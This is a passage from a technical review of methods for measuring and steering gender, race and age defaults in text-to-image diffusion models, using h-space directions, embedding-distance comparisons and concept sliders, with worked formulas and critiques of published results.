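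Zhang and colleagues instead trained a set of directions to be easy to tell apart. Their program picks a direction and a strength at random and generates an image with and without that shift. A second network then predicts the direction and strength from the two images. At first, the shifts turned every handwritten digit into a fixed, meaningless pattern, which made the second network's task easy. The team solved this by adding a discriminator, a network that penalises unrealistic images.

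*NoiseCLR* (2023) finds directions with contrastive learning, which trains a system to treat some pairs as similar and others as different. Here, the effects of one direction on different images count as similar, and the effects of two different directions count as different. The method compares the denoiser's noise predictions over several steps instead of finished pictures. It works on text-to-image models and needs no labels.

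### Labelled examples and how to remove gender from a smile

With labelled images, finding a direction takes only subtraction. Haas and colleagues used a classifier for 40 facial attributes to sort generated faces and kept those with the highest and lowest scores. They paired n images that have the attribute with n that don't, and averaged the differences in bottleneck activations:

v = (1/n) Σ (h_i⁺ − h_i⁻)

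A few labelled examples gave a usable smile direction. The same calculation on the starting noise needed more than 200.

This average is often entangled with other attributes. Suppose women make up 70 percent of the smiling faces and 40 percent of the others. The result then contains the smile plus 0.3 times the difference between female and male faces. To remove the unwanted part, Haas and colleagues subtract the projection of one direction onto the other:

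v_{1⊥2} = v₁ − (v₁·v₂ / ‖v₂‖²) v₂

In a two-dimensional example, the first number stands for smiling and the second for gender, with positive values meaning female. The smile direction is v₁ = (4, 2), so it also makes faces more female. The gender direction is v₂ = (0, 2). The dot product v₁·v₂ is 4, and so is ‖v₂‖², so the method subtracts v₂ once and leaves (4, 0), which changes only the smile.

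However, the projection removes an estimated gender direction, which also comes from examples and may contain some smiling. If the estimate is (1, 3), its dot product with (4, 2) and its squared length are both 10, so the result is (4, 2) − (1, 3) = (3, −1). This vector is at right angles to the estimated gender direction, but it now makes faces more male.

Haas and colleagues tested the method on five attributes. They used CLIP to score 100 faces before and after each edit, and repeated the test ten times. The table shows how much each edit changed its intended attribute and how much it changed gender.

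| Edit | Intended change, original | Intended change, projected | Gender change, original | Gender change, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Age | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

The original smile direction changed the gender score more than the smile score, and the projection removed most of this effect on gender. But the projection also weakened the gender edit by about 40 percent and raised the glasses edit's effect on hats from 0.14 to 0.36, which is almost as large as its effect on glasses. Some of the measured entanglement may be an artifact of CLIP, if CLIP associates glasses or hats with men.

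The unprojected directions are informative because the gender component of a smile direction reflects how often the model draws smiling people as women. But counting the women among the smiling faces would reveal the same association.

### A vector for what the prompt leaves out

Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, found directions in Stable Diffusion 1.4 without a classifier, CLIP's image encoder or hand-labelled photographs. They used the gap between a marked and an underspecified prompt:

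1. Generate 1,000 images from a prompt that names the attribute, such as "a female face".
2. Pick one of the images and add noise to it at a random strength.
3. Give the model the noisy image and the prompt "a face", add a vector c to the bottleneck activations, and let it predict the noise.
4. Adjust c slightly to reduce the error, leave the model's weights unchanged, and repeat from step 2, for 10,000 rounds in all.

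The vector they want is

c* = argmin_c Σ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t⁺, t, τ(y⁻), c)‖²

where x_t⁺ is the noisy image of a woman and y⁻ is the prompt that doesn't mention gender. Since nothing else can change, c can reduce the error only by supplying information that the prompt lacks. It probably matters most when the noise is heavy, because with light noise the network can already see that the face is a woman's. One vector of 81,920 numbers serves for all steps.

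Like an average of labelled examples, c can be entangled with other attributes that the images of women share, such as youth.

For their fairness test, Li and colleagues trained vectors for male, female, Black, white and Asian, always with "person" as the neutral word. To draw a doctor, for example, the program picks one of the gender vectors with equal probability and adds it at every step, h ← h + c. They generated 150 images for each of 36 professions and labelled them with CLIP. Their score, the deviation ratio, is the largest gap between any group's share of the images and an equal share, divided by the largest possible gap. With two genders, this equals the risk difference.

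| Attribute and prompts | Unedited | UCE | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.68 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gender, with "successful" added | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.23 |
| Race | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Race, with "successful" added | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The two methods perform similarly on plain prompts, but adding "successful" undoes much of UCE's gender correction, because UCE corrects the professions on its list but not the association of "successful" with men. The bottleneck vectors don't depend on the wording in this way. They were learned from "person" but also worked for professions not used in training, which is some evidence that a direction can work for untried prompts. Professions that were already balanced mostly stayed balanced. Counselors, whom UCE had made less balanced, only went from 0.00 to 0.02 with the vectors.

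Some of this balance comes from the design of the test. Applying each vector to half of the images produces an even split if the vectors always work, whatever the model's default. Nine professions scored exactly 0.00, which would rarely happen if a vector were chosen at random for each image, so Li and colleagues probably assigned the vectors in equal numbers. The professions that stayed skewed are more informative about the model.

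| Profession | Unedited | With the gender vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Sheriff | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Mechanic | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Nurse | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Hairdresser | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Construction worker | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A score of 0.80 for construction workers means that about 90 percent were still men. If the male vector always produced men, the female vector produced women in only about 20 percent of its images. For nurses, if the female vector always produced women, the male vector produced men in about 38 percent of its images.

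In the unedited images, every mechanic and every construction worker was a man, so the two professions had the same score. The same vectors nearly balanced the genders of the mechanics but had little effect on the construction workers. This suggests that some of the model's defaults are stronger than others, a difference that counting can't show once both professions reach 100 percent. One possible reason is that nine of Stable Diffusion's 16 cross-attention layers come after the bottleneck, where "construction worker" can push the image back towards a man.

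Other explanations are possible. With only 150 images per profession, the true rates may have differed by a few percentage points before steering. CLIP may also have labelled women in helmets as men. A more direct test would be to raise the strength of the vector gradually and record the strength at which half of the images change gender. Li and colleagues show in example pictures that gender changes gradually with strength, but their fairness test used a single strength.

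### What a working direction proves

A direction that changes gender shows that the model can draw both genders and that the bottleneck can influence which one appears. It doesn't show which gender the model draws by default, because a model that drew 96 percent male doctors and one that drew 96 percent female doctors could both have working male and female vectors. Finding the default requires measuring where the model's activations lie when the prompt leaves gender open, for instance by comparing them with the activations for prompts that specify a gender.

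The loss used by Li and colleagues offers another way to measure a model's default assumptions. If the model already defaults to a man for the prompt "a photo of a person", a male vector can reduce the error only slightly, while a female vector can reduce it more. Comparing the two reductions would indicate which gender the model defaults to. Li and colleagues used their vectors to change images and did not make this comparison.

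Unsupervised methods might turn up a default nobody had thought to count, such as posture. But the vectors they return are unlabeled, so someone has to look at the edited images and decide what changed, and a component that looks like "gender" might mainly change hair length and make-up. Haas and colleagues found the components harder to interpret in models of churches and bedrooms than in models of faces. Li and colleagues add that such a search may not find directions for the attributes relevant to fairness.

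Supervised methods find only the directions someone looks for. Subtracting the average of one group of images from the average of another gives a direction even when the label is meaningless, because any two groups differ slightly. A useful check is to shuffle the labels, calculate a new direction and see whether it changes the images less than the original does.

Treating an attribute as a straight line also has limits. Li and colleagues compared two ways of reducing sexual content, subtracting a "sexual" vector and adding a separately trained "anti-sexual" vector. On a set of risky prompts, the share of images that detectors flagged fell from 37 percent to 30 percent with subtraction and to 22 percent with the separate vector. Reversing a direction therefore has some of the intended effect, but the direction for "female" may not be the exact reverse of the direction for "male".

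### Work on h-space in 2026

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, criticise straight-line edits for a different reason. Adding a vector usually changes the length of the activation:

‖h + λΔh‖² = ‖h‖² + 2λ h·Δh + λ²‖Δh‖²

Adding a shift of length 5 at a right angle to an h of length 10 increases its length to √125, or about 11.2. Jeong, Kwon and Uh (2024) found in *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models*, where they moved content from one image into another, that the lengths of the bottleneck activations and the skip connections normally vary together. Breaking this relation causes visible flaws. Sun and colleagues therefore rotate the activation and keep its length fixed. Because h-space has no ready-made controls, they take the attributes to edit from StyleGAN, an older type of image generator whose internal controls are easier to separate. On a standard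 collection of faces, their edits scored 26.8 on FID, a measure of how far generated images are from real ones, compared with 53.9 for Asyrp.

Lee and colleagues extend the approach of Li and colleagues to painting. They observe that a model asked for "Van Gogh style" tends to repeat a few famous works, which reflects a default assumption about what an artist's style includes. To avoid this, they give the model hundreds of an artist's paintings, always with the prompt "A painting", and train a small network to supply the missing style at the bottleneck. Other work, such as *CASL* (2026), trains sparse features on the same layer.

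*Unified Backbone Refinement for Diffusion Models via Internal-Latent Analysis* (2026) argues that repeated downsampling before the bottleneck averages out noise, making the bottleneck a more stable place to detect and suppress unwanted content. The paper also reports results for Hunyuan-DiT, a transformer to which that argument doesn't directly apply.

Transformers have no bottleneck, so *Debias Anything* (2026) uses the tokens of an intermediate block in place of h-space. A small adapter maps these activations, at every noise level, into the embedding space of an image-text encoder. Pairs of prompts define the attribute in that space, and the method steers a whole batch of images towards chosen proportions. In a standard diffusion transformer, every block has the same number of positions, so the shape of the network doesn't indicate which block to use, and researchers have to find a suitable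 one by experiment.

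## Which marked prompt the underspecified prompt resembles

The most direct way to find a default inside the model is to compare its internal state for "a doctor" with its states for "a male doctor" and "a female doctor". If the state for "a doctor" is much closer to the one for "a male doctor", the model's default is probably male.

Researchers usually measure closeness by cosine similarity, or by cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity. Suppose "a doctor" has a similarity of 0.93 to "a male doctor" and 0.90 to "a female doctor". The distances are 0.07 and 0.10, so "a doctor" leans towards men by 0.03.

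### Triplets of prompts with the same noise

Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, built triplets of prompts that differ only in gender. They took captions from four image collections, keeping those with the word "person" or "people" and no other word for a human being, and swapped in "woman" or "man". The swapping sometimes went wrong, as in "a small men of people hikes through a forest". ChatGPT wrote a fifth set of 811 sentences about professions, such as an ecologist studying a forest, and the team put "female" or "male" before the profession. They built about 73,000 triplets and used the same starting noise to generate images for all three prompts in each triplet.

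The team compared the prompts at three stages: the text embedding, the final latent and the finished image. The table shows the average similarity between neutral prompts and their marked versions for captions from one collection, Conceptual Captions.

| Stable Diffusion version | Text, masculine | Text, feminine | Final latent, masculine | Final latent, feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.931 | 0.909 | 0.798 | 0.770 |
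| 2.0 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.790 | 0.767 |
| 2.1 | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.782 | 0.755 |

The underspecified prompt's final latents were closer to those of the masculine version in all five sets of prompts and all three models. This is unlikely to be due to chance, since a single caption about a person watching balloons, run with 1,000 seeds, gave similarities of 0.829 for "man" and 0.789 for "woman".

Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias originates in the text embedding and carries through to the image, but their results only partly support this. The lean in the text is about a tenth as large in version 2.0 as in 1.4 (0.002 and 0.022), while the lean in the latents is nearly the same (0.023 and 0.028). The versions use different text encoders, though, so their similarities may not be on the same scale. The profession prompts are a stronger counterexample. In versions 2.0 and 2.1, their text similarities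 were practically tied, at 0.85783 for masculine and 0.85784 for feminine, yet the latents still leaned masculine by 0.013 and 0.019.

Either the denoiser adds its own gender bias, or the similarity between whole embeddings misses the small part that encodes gender. Inserting "female" before a profession also shifts every later word by one position. If the embeddings are compared position by position, this shift could hide a small gender effect, and it would explain why the text similarities are much lower for professions (0.86) than for captions (0.98).

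### Comparing finished images

The final latent is a compressed version of the finished image, so comparing latents adds little to comparing images. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023), in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, compared only finished images. To compare two prompts, they generated 50 images for each with Stable Diffusion 2.1, converted the images to CLIP vectors and averaged the similarity over all 2,500 pairs. Images of "a person" had an average similarity of 0.64 to images of "a man", 0.59 to "a woman" and 0.41 to "a person of nonbinary gender".

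A gap like this can appear even if the model has no default. In an invented example, two images of men have an average similarity of 0.70, two images of women 0.60, and a man and a woman 0.55. If "a person" produces equal numbers of men and women, its images have an average similarity of (0.70 + 0.55)/2 = 0.625 to images of men and (0.60 + 0.55)/2 = 0.575 to images of women. This gap of 0.05 is as large as the one Ghosh and Caliskan found, but it arises only because the images of women are more varied.

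The result also depends on the similarity measure. For COCO and Flickr30k, the two largest caption collections that Wu and colleagues used, the neutral images were slightly closer to the feminine ones in all three models when compared using CLIP. They were closer to the masculine ones when compared using DINO, a network trained on images without captions.

### Objects that nobody asked for

Wu and colleagues also used software to name and outline the objects in each image. They counted how often each object appeared in images from masculine and feminine prompts, then scored it by the share of those appearances that came from masculine prompts. In version 2.0, with captions from Flickr30k, "baseball team" scored 0.91 and "golfer" 0.86, while "salad" scored 0.22 and "family" 0.11.

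These scores compare two marked prompts, so they describe defaults that remain after the prompt specifies a gender. For neutral prompts, the team compared the lists of objects within each triplet. In all 15 combinations of model and prompt set, the objects in neutral images were more similar to those in masculine images than to those in feminine images. So when a model draws a man for a neutral prompt, it also tends to include the objects it usually draws around men.

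To study how objects enter a picture, the team sorted them into five prompt-image dependency groups. An object is "explicit" if the prompt names it. It is "guided" if at least 70 percent of its area (25 percent for people) lies inside the DAAM attention region of some word in the prompt.

| Group | Named in the prompt | Inside a word's attention region | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicitly guided | Yes | Yes | Guitar, umbrella |
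| Implicitly guided | No | Yes | Shirt, picnic basket |
| Explicitly independent | Yes | No | Park, church |
| Implicitly independent | No | No | Grass, crowd |
| Hidden | Yes | Not detected in the image | Daytime, game |

The frequency of objects in the two implicit groups differed with the gender in the prompt for every model and every set of prompts. The frequency of objects named in the prompt usually did not differ significantly, except in COCO, where explicitly guided objects differed in all three models. COCO is by far the largest set, with about 51,000 triplets, so the smaller sets may have had too few images to reveal a small effect.

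With captions from Conceptual Captions, 91 percent of the images from version 2.0 contained at least one implicitly guided object. But an object can be "guided" by a word that didn't cause it, as the laptop and mouse example showed.

The object labels have errors too. *Revealing Gender Bias from Prompt to Image in Stable Diffusion* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025), an expanded journal version, lists "cocktail dress" among the clothes most associated with men, with a score of 0.95 in three of the caption sets. The software was probably mislabelling men's evening wear. People also checked 346 nouns from 100 prompts against the images and found that the software most often missed "woman", "street" and "people".

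Apart from the attention maps, all of this comes from auditing the generated images. Labelling more of each image revealed defaults about settings and clothing.

### Reading the bottleneck in one step

Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025), in *SCALEX*, made the comparison in h-space, before the image is finished. Because activations there vary from step to step, the team used a latent consistency model, a diffusion model with extra training that lets it predict the finished image from any noise level in a single step. A small set of added weights turns Stable Diffusion into such a model. The measurement then works as follows:

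1. Write a description without gender, such as "a doctor examining an X-ray in a radiology room", and make a male and a female version of it.
2. Run all three prompts for one step from the same noise, and save the bottleneck activations h₀, h_m and h_f.
3. Calculate Δ = d(h_f, h₀) − d(h_m, h₀), where d is the cosine distance. A positive Δ means that the neutral prompt is closer to the male version.
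4. Average Δ over seeds and descriptions.

The team also checked that the vectors affect the image. They subtracted the activations for "a portrait of a man" from those for "a portrait of a woman" and added the difference while the model generated images of a king, a farmer and a scientist, all of whom became women. Vectors from the consistency model also worked in ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5. The evidence for both results is a few example pictures.

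### The test on ten professions

Zeng and colleagues studied ten professions, with ten descriptions each, and used CLIP to label the gender in images from the neutral prompts. CLIP's labels matched theirs on 96 percent of the 1,800 images they labelled by hand.

| Profession | Women, SD 1.5 | Δ, SD 1.5 | Women, SDXL | Δ, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 58.3% | −0.0003 | 60.0% | 0.0107 |
| Scientist | 41.7% | 0.0088 | 33.3% | 0.0172 |
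| Chef | 11.7% | 0.0138 | 3.3% | 0.0185 |
| Lawyer | 25.0% | 0.0145 | 10.0% | 0.0398 |
| Farmer | 23.3% | 0.0153 | 10.0% | 0.0472 |
| Doctor | 45.0% | 0.0170 | 23.3% | 0.0371 |
| Police officer | 10.0% | 0.0295 | 6.7% | 0.0616 |
| Engineer | 1.7% | 0.0394 | 6.7% | 0.0428 |
| Construction worker | 1.7% | 0.0428 | 0.0% | 0.0736 |
| Pilot | 1.7% | 0.0470 | 0.0% | 0.0917 |

The professions with the largest male lean mostly have the fewest women. The correlation between Δ and the share of women, calculated from the table, is −0.86 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and −0.69 for SDXL. With only ten professions, the 95 percent intervals are wide, running from about −0.97 to −0.50 for version 1.5 and from about −0.92 to −0.11 for SDXL. Leaving out teachers, the most balanced profession for version 1.5, weakens the correlations to −0.81 and −0.64.

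The distance is only a rough guide to the share of women, even with a correlation of −0.86. A straight line fitted to the ten results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a typical error of 11 percentage points, about the same as the error from counting 15 images. Measuring the distance also saves little time here. One step takes about 1.1 seconds per prompt, so ten descriptions in three versions take 33 seconds for a single seed, enough time to generate 11 images at three seconds each.

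There is a simple reason for distances and counts to agree. Suppose that at each seed the activations for "a pilot" exactly match those for either "a male pilot" or "a female pilot", and let D be the distance between those two. Then Δ equals D at every seed that gives a man and −D at every seed that gives a woman. If p is the share of women, the average is

Δ = (1 − 2p) · D

In this idealised case, Δ contains the same information as a count, scaled by how differently the model represents men and women in that profession. Real activations won't fit this formula exactly, and the neutral prompt may fall somewhere between the two marked ones. Only these departures could show something about the default that a count can't.

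### Doctors and chefs

Doctors are the clearest exception in the table. Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 45 percent of them as women, compared with 12 percent of chefs, but the male lean was larger for doctors (0.0170) than for chefs (0.0138). The percentages fit 60 images per profession, which would mean 27 female doctors and 7 female chefs, a difference too large to be sampling error. The distances have no published error margins, so the small difference in lean could be noise, but the leans are still surprisingly similar for two professions with such different counts.

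The count of women among the doctors may be too high, so the model may not have a hidden male assumption that doesn't show in its images. Orgad and colleagues found 12 percent women among the physicians drawn by the closely related version 1.4. In the new test, four of the ten descriptions of doctors mention other people: a patient, a nurse, a child and a team. CLIP labels the whole picture, so a male doctor beside a female nurse could count as a woman. The distance is less sensitive to this because the nurse is likely to appear in the neutral, male and female versions alike, so much of her effect cancels out.

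The idealised formula gives some support to this explanation. For the eight professions other than doctors and teachers, it implies a D between 0.018 and 0.053 in Stable Diffusion 1.5. If 45 percent of the doctors were women, their D would have to be 0.17, more than three times the highest of these values. A figure of 12 percent would require a D of about 0.022, which is within that range. The distance may therefore indicate a labelling problem. Someone could check by eye, recording the gender of the doctor in each of the 60 pictures.

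The setting could also change which doctors the model draws, since one description places the doctor in a maternity ward. Li, Chang and Chen (2025) studied this effect in *How Bias Binds*, using prompts like "an assistant wearing a pink hat". In CLIP's embeddings, "pink" was close to images of women, while "hat" was closer to images of men. When they added various contexts to prompts, the average gender skew in Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.97 to 0.63 for nurses and from 0.96 to 0.69 for mechanics, on a scale where 1 means only one gender. A result for doctors in ten particular scenes may therefore not apply to "a photo of a doctor".

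### Pilots and construction workers

SDXL generated no women as pilots or construction workers, but the male lean was larger for pilots (0.0917) than for construction workers (0.0736). This could be a difference in defaults that counting the women in the images can't detect. Pilots also had the larger male lean in Stable Diffusion 1.5, where each profession had one woman in 60 images, so random noise is a less likely explanation.

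In the formula, though, Δ equals D when the model never draws women. The larger value for pilots might only mean that the model represents male and female pilots more differently than male and female construction workers, whose helmets and high-visibility vests could make them look more alike. The extra difference for pilots might not even concern gender. If "a female pilot" tends to pose beside the plane while "a pilot" sits in the cockpit, the change of scene increases the distance to the female version. Zeng and colleagues treat attributes that consistently come with gender as part of what the model has learned. That is reasonable for studying associations, but it means a larger Δ doesn't necessarily indicate a stronger assumption that the person is a man.

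Dividing Δ by D would correct for how different the two marked versions are, but the table doesn't include D. Steering could provide a separate test, though nobody has reported this experiment. If the pilot prompt needed a stronger female vector than the construction worker prompt before any women appeared, the distance would have predicted a real difference between two defaults with identical counts.

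The same problem affects comparisons between models. Zeng and colleagues take the larger distances in SDXL as a sign of stronger gender bias. The counts are mostly consistent with this, since the share of women fell for eight of the ten professions. But for engineers, the share of women rose from 1.7 to 6.7 percent, and Δ also rose. SDXL's bottleneck has 16 times as many numbers as version 1.5's, and distances in the two spaces may have different scales.

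### How much depends on the wording

To test whether the results depend on the words "male" and "female", Zeng and colleagues repeated the measurement with five other ways of marking gender. The table gives the correlation between each alternative's results and the original results across the ten professions.

| Marking | SD 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| Man or woman | 0.92 | At least 0.96 |
| She or he is a doctor | 0.84 | At least 0.96 |
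| A doctor who is a woman or man | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Sarah or John, a doctor | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Ms. or Mr. with a surname | 0.72 | 0.50 |

The ranking of professions is fairly stable in version 1.5 but less so in SDXL, where a small gap between two professions could disappear if the prompt were phrased differently. Names can also suggest an age or a region, which may explain part of the disagreement between rankings.

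This test varied the marked prompts much more than the neutral ones, but neutral wording can matter a lot. Balestri suggests that "someone" has female associations in GPT Image 1.5's latent space, which would explain why using the word reversed that system's default. Outsiders can't test this on a closed system, but they could measure how far "someone" and "a human being" are from the marked prompts in an open model.

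Four of the 100 supposedly neutral descriptions contain "his" or "her", such as a teacher organising a field trip "with her students". Zeng, Chen and Wong (2024) report the same figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 in *Decoding Diffusion*, an earlier version of the work. They had ChatGPT write gendered descriptions and then removed the gender words, so these pronouns may be leftovers. The four descriptions can't explain the main trend, but the one among the ten for teachers could shift the result for that occupation, because its Δ is almost zero.

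### Earlier experience with word embeddings

Language researchers had already asked whether distances between vectors predict biased behaviour. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) concludes that a common measure of bias in word embeddings doesn't predict bias in the systems that use them. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) objected that the measurements taken in the embeddings and in the systems had often concerned different biases. When they matched the words used in both measurements, they found moderate to high correlations for some tests and almost none for others.

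Cosine measures can also show a bias where none exists. *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) describes shuffling the words of Wikipedia, which destroys their context but keeps their frequency. Frequent words still tended to score as male. Studies of image models need a similar control, because "female doctor" and "male doctor" may not be equally common in captions. One could replace the gender words with a pair that should make no visible difference in most scenes, such as "left-handed" and "right-handed". If the underspecified prompt were still consistently closer to one of them, that would suggest the words themselves affect the measure.

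*LightFair* (2025) compares 80 occupations, with 500 images each, and finds that Stable Diffusion's images are more skewed when the occupation's text embedding is much closer to images of one gender. It then trains the text encoder to make the embedding equally distant from images of each gender, which is a stronger test than the correlation. This lowered the gender skew from 0.73 to 0.30 in version 1.5 and from 0.85 to 0.33 in version 2.1. The paper proves that equal distances and equal gender shares are equivalent under certain assumptions, but the remaining skew shows that training for equal distances doesn't guarantee equal shares in practice. The training also included terms for image quality and may not have made the distances exactly equal.

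### Searching beyond a list of professions

Measuring distances saves much more time when many prompts share the same two reference points. Zeng and colleagues had ChatGPT write descriptions of faces without gender words, 20 for each of 12 features, such as hair, eyes and chin. They compared each description with "a photo portrait of a man" and "a photo portrait of a woman", and ranked the descriptions by the difference between the two distances. Taking the difference removes effects unrelated to gender. For instance, if both reference portraits are in black and white, a colour portrait is further from both.

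Among the hairstyles, a bald head with a well-groomed beard was closest to "man", with a difference of 0.201. Slicked-back hair with an undercut scored 0.119, and shoulder-length hair with soft curls was closest to "woman", at −0.208. The ranking agreed well with the genders that CLIP assigned to the generated images. Measuring all 240 descriptions takes about four and a half minutes per seed in Stable Diffusion 1.5, while generating 60 images for each description would take 12 hours at three seconds per image. Even a rough ranking could therefore help an auditor choose which prompts to sample.

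The team's last method needs no attribute chosen in advance. It collects bottleneck vectors for a large set of ordinary captions, groups similar vectors automatically, and uses a language model to describe what the captions in each group have in common. With 500,000 captions from LAION, the groups included weddings, basketball, bathrooms and phone cases. The team also applied the ranking to race and the grouping to captions about food.

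Each vector comes with a caption, so researchers can tell what a group is about without generating and inspecting images. But a group of wedding captions shows only that the model represents weddings similarly. Finding the model's default assumptions about who is getting married still requires choosing an attribute and comparing the captions with marked versions, or generating wedding images and inspecting them.

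## Concept sliders and directions in the model's weights

A concept slider changes a model's weights by an amount the user can adjust, instead of adding a vector to the model's activations. An age slider makes the person in the picture older at positive settings and younger at negative ones. Sliders are mainly meant for artists, but their side effects are also evidence about the model's assumptions. If making people older also turns some of the women into men, the model may associate age with gender.

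### How a direction can lie in the weights

All the weights of a model, listed in order, form one long vector. A change to the weights is another vector of the same length, and adding more or less of it moves the model along a line. Large models have billions of weights, so sliders use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap way to fine-tune a model that researchers first used for language models. For a layer with original weights W₀, it sets

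W = W₀ + αBA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where r, called the rank, is small. Training leaves W₀ unchanged and adjusts only B and A. The factor α sets the strength of the change.

In the deepest layers of Stable Diffusion 1.4, the cross-attention value matrix turns the 768 numbers of a token embedding into 1,280 numbers, so it has 983,040 entries. At rank 4, B has 5,120 entries and A has 3,072, for a total of 8,192 numbers to train, less than 1 percent of the full matrix. At rank 1, the total is 2,048.

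At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, and the layer's output for an input x becomes

Wx = W₀x + α(a·x)b

The layer adds the direction *b* in proportion to how well the input matches *a*, whereas ordinary steering adds its vector regardless of the input. TIME's edit for a single word has the same rank-one form, but TIME calculates *a* and *b* with a formula, while a slider learns them through training.

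### How Concept Sliders learn from opposite prompts

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, train these small matrices from a few words. For an age slider, the target concept c_t could be "person", and the two opposites c₊ and c₋ could be "old person" and "young person". The model with the slider, ε_θ*, learns to predict

ε_θ*(x, c_t, t) = ε_θ(x, c_t, t) + η [ε_θ(x, c₊, t) − ε_θ(x, c₋, t)]

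Here ε_θ is the original model, x is a partly denoised image of a person, and η sets the size of the shift. The original model supplies all three predictions on the right side of the equation, so training needs no photographs. After training, the user adjusts the strength of the edit through α. Raising α has the same effect as retraining with a larger η, and a negative α reverses the edit.

The formula multiplies the probability of each image X by (P(c₊|X) / P(c₋|X))^η. Any difference between the images for the two opposite prompts affects this ratio, so an age slider can also change traits it was not meant to change, such as gender. Suppose a model draws men in 70 percent of its images of "an old person", but in 50 percent for "a young person" and for "a person". If gender and apparent age are otherwise independent, a slider with η = 1 multiplies the odds of a man by (0.7/0.5) / (0.3/0.5)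 = 7/3, which raises the share of men from 50 to 70 percent.

To prevent this, Gandikota and colleagues add a list P of attributes to preserve:

ε_θ*(x, c_t, t) = ε_θ(x, c_t, t) + η Σ_P [ε_θ(x, (c₊, p), t) − ε_θ(x, (c₋, p), t)]

When the list contains race names, one term compares "old Asian person" with "young Asian person", and another compares "old Black person" with "young Black person". Both prompts in each comparison name the same race, so most of the effect of race cancels out. These comparisons keep unwanted attributes out of the direction during training, whereas the projection used in h-space removes them from a finished direction. The comparisons only cover attributes that someone put on the list.

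### What the experiments found

Gandikota and colleagues tested their sliders mainly on Stable Diffusion XL, with 2,500 images per concept. They compared the sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt, which changes the prompt but reuses attention maps from the original image, and with "composition", which adds the prediction for a second prompt such as "old person" during generation and needs no training. They also trained some sliders without the preservation term and others without the low-rank limit. The table gives the results for age.

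| Method | Gain in CLIP's match to the edit | Visible change to the picture (LPIPS) | Images whose race or gender changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept slider | 3.93 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Without the preservation term | 3.39 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| Without the low-rank limit | 3.18 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 1.10 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Composition | 3.14 | 0.13 | 0.38 |

The paper calls the last column a percentage, but the values are presumably fractions, so 0.36 means 36 percent. The full slider made people look older more effectively than the other methods, as measured by CLIP's score, and changed the rest of the picture least. For rust, the slider and Prompt-to-Prompt had almost the same CLIP score (7.60 and 7.67), but the slider still changed the picture much less.

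The 10 percent rate may understate how strongly the model ties age to race and gender. The team left the slider off for the first steps of generation to preserve the picture's layout, and found that switching it on with 750 to 850 of the 1,000 noise levels remaining worked best. Broad features form early, so the gender of some people in the pictures may already have been settled by then.

### Unwanted changes as evidence of entanglement

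Without the preservation term, the age slider changed race or gender in more than a third of the images. It also disrupted the picture more, with an LPIPS almost three times as high, but this can't explain the whole effect. The slider without the low-rank limit disrupted the picture even more, yet changed race or gender only about half as often.

The changes in race or gender probably come from the model's own predictions for "old person", which differ from its predictions for "person" in more than age. The slider's training doesn't seem to be the cause, because composition involves no training and changed race or gender about as often as the slider did without the preservation term.

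The rate doesn't show which groups the model associates with old age, because it combines race with gender and counts changes in both directions. Suppose that in 100 images an age slider turns 20 women into men and 4 men into women. The net shift of 16 is evidence that the model associates old age with men. If the slider instead turned 12 women into men and 12 men into women, the rate would be the same, but the changes would only show that the edit doesn't keep gender fixed.

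An auditor could find the same association by counting men in images of "an old person" and "a young person". The slider gives a more precise estimate, because each original and its edited version start from the same noise. In the first example, the margin of error for the net shift is about 9 percentage points, compared with about 13 for two separate sets of 100 images.

People who use sliders also have to deal with these side effects. *VIBE* (2026) describes an image editor whose training data include pairs of pictures made with Concept Sliders for surprise, age, weight and muscularity. Its developers required the person's gender to stay the same in every pair, and they limited the change in apparent age to three years for every slider except age. Counting the pairs that failed these checks for each slider would give a simple measure of entanglement.

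Zhu, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *CompSlider*, show that age and smile sliders interfere with each other. Applying a smile slider and then an age slider gave a young person with a closed smile, while the same settings in the reverse order gave an open smile. They attribute this to the training images, in which people of different ages don't smile equally often. Their system controls 16 attributes together and trains on random combinations of them as well as combinations found in photographs. It scored 14 percent on their measure of entanglement, compared with 27 percent for Concept Sliders, although the methods used different image models.

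A preservation list makes a slider better for artists but less useful for an audit. Once training has separated age from smiling, the slider no longer shows that the underlying model links them. An auditor should therefore use the version trained without the list.

Similar side effects appear without sliders. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that balancing the gender of nurses also changed their ages. The share who looked elderly rose from almost zero to 33.5 percent. When the same method diversified the ethnicity of firefighters, the share who looked young fell from 68.5 to 26.5 percent, but their gender didn't change. The paper attributes these shifts to entanglement between the attributes.

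### What a model can draw and what it draws by default

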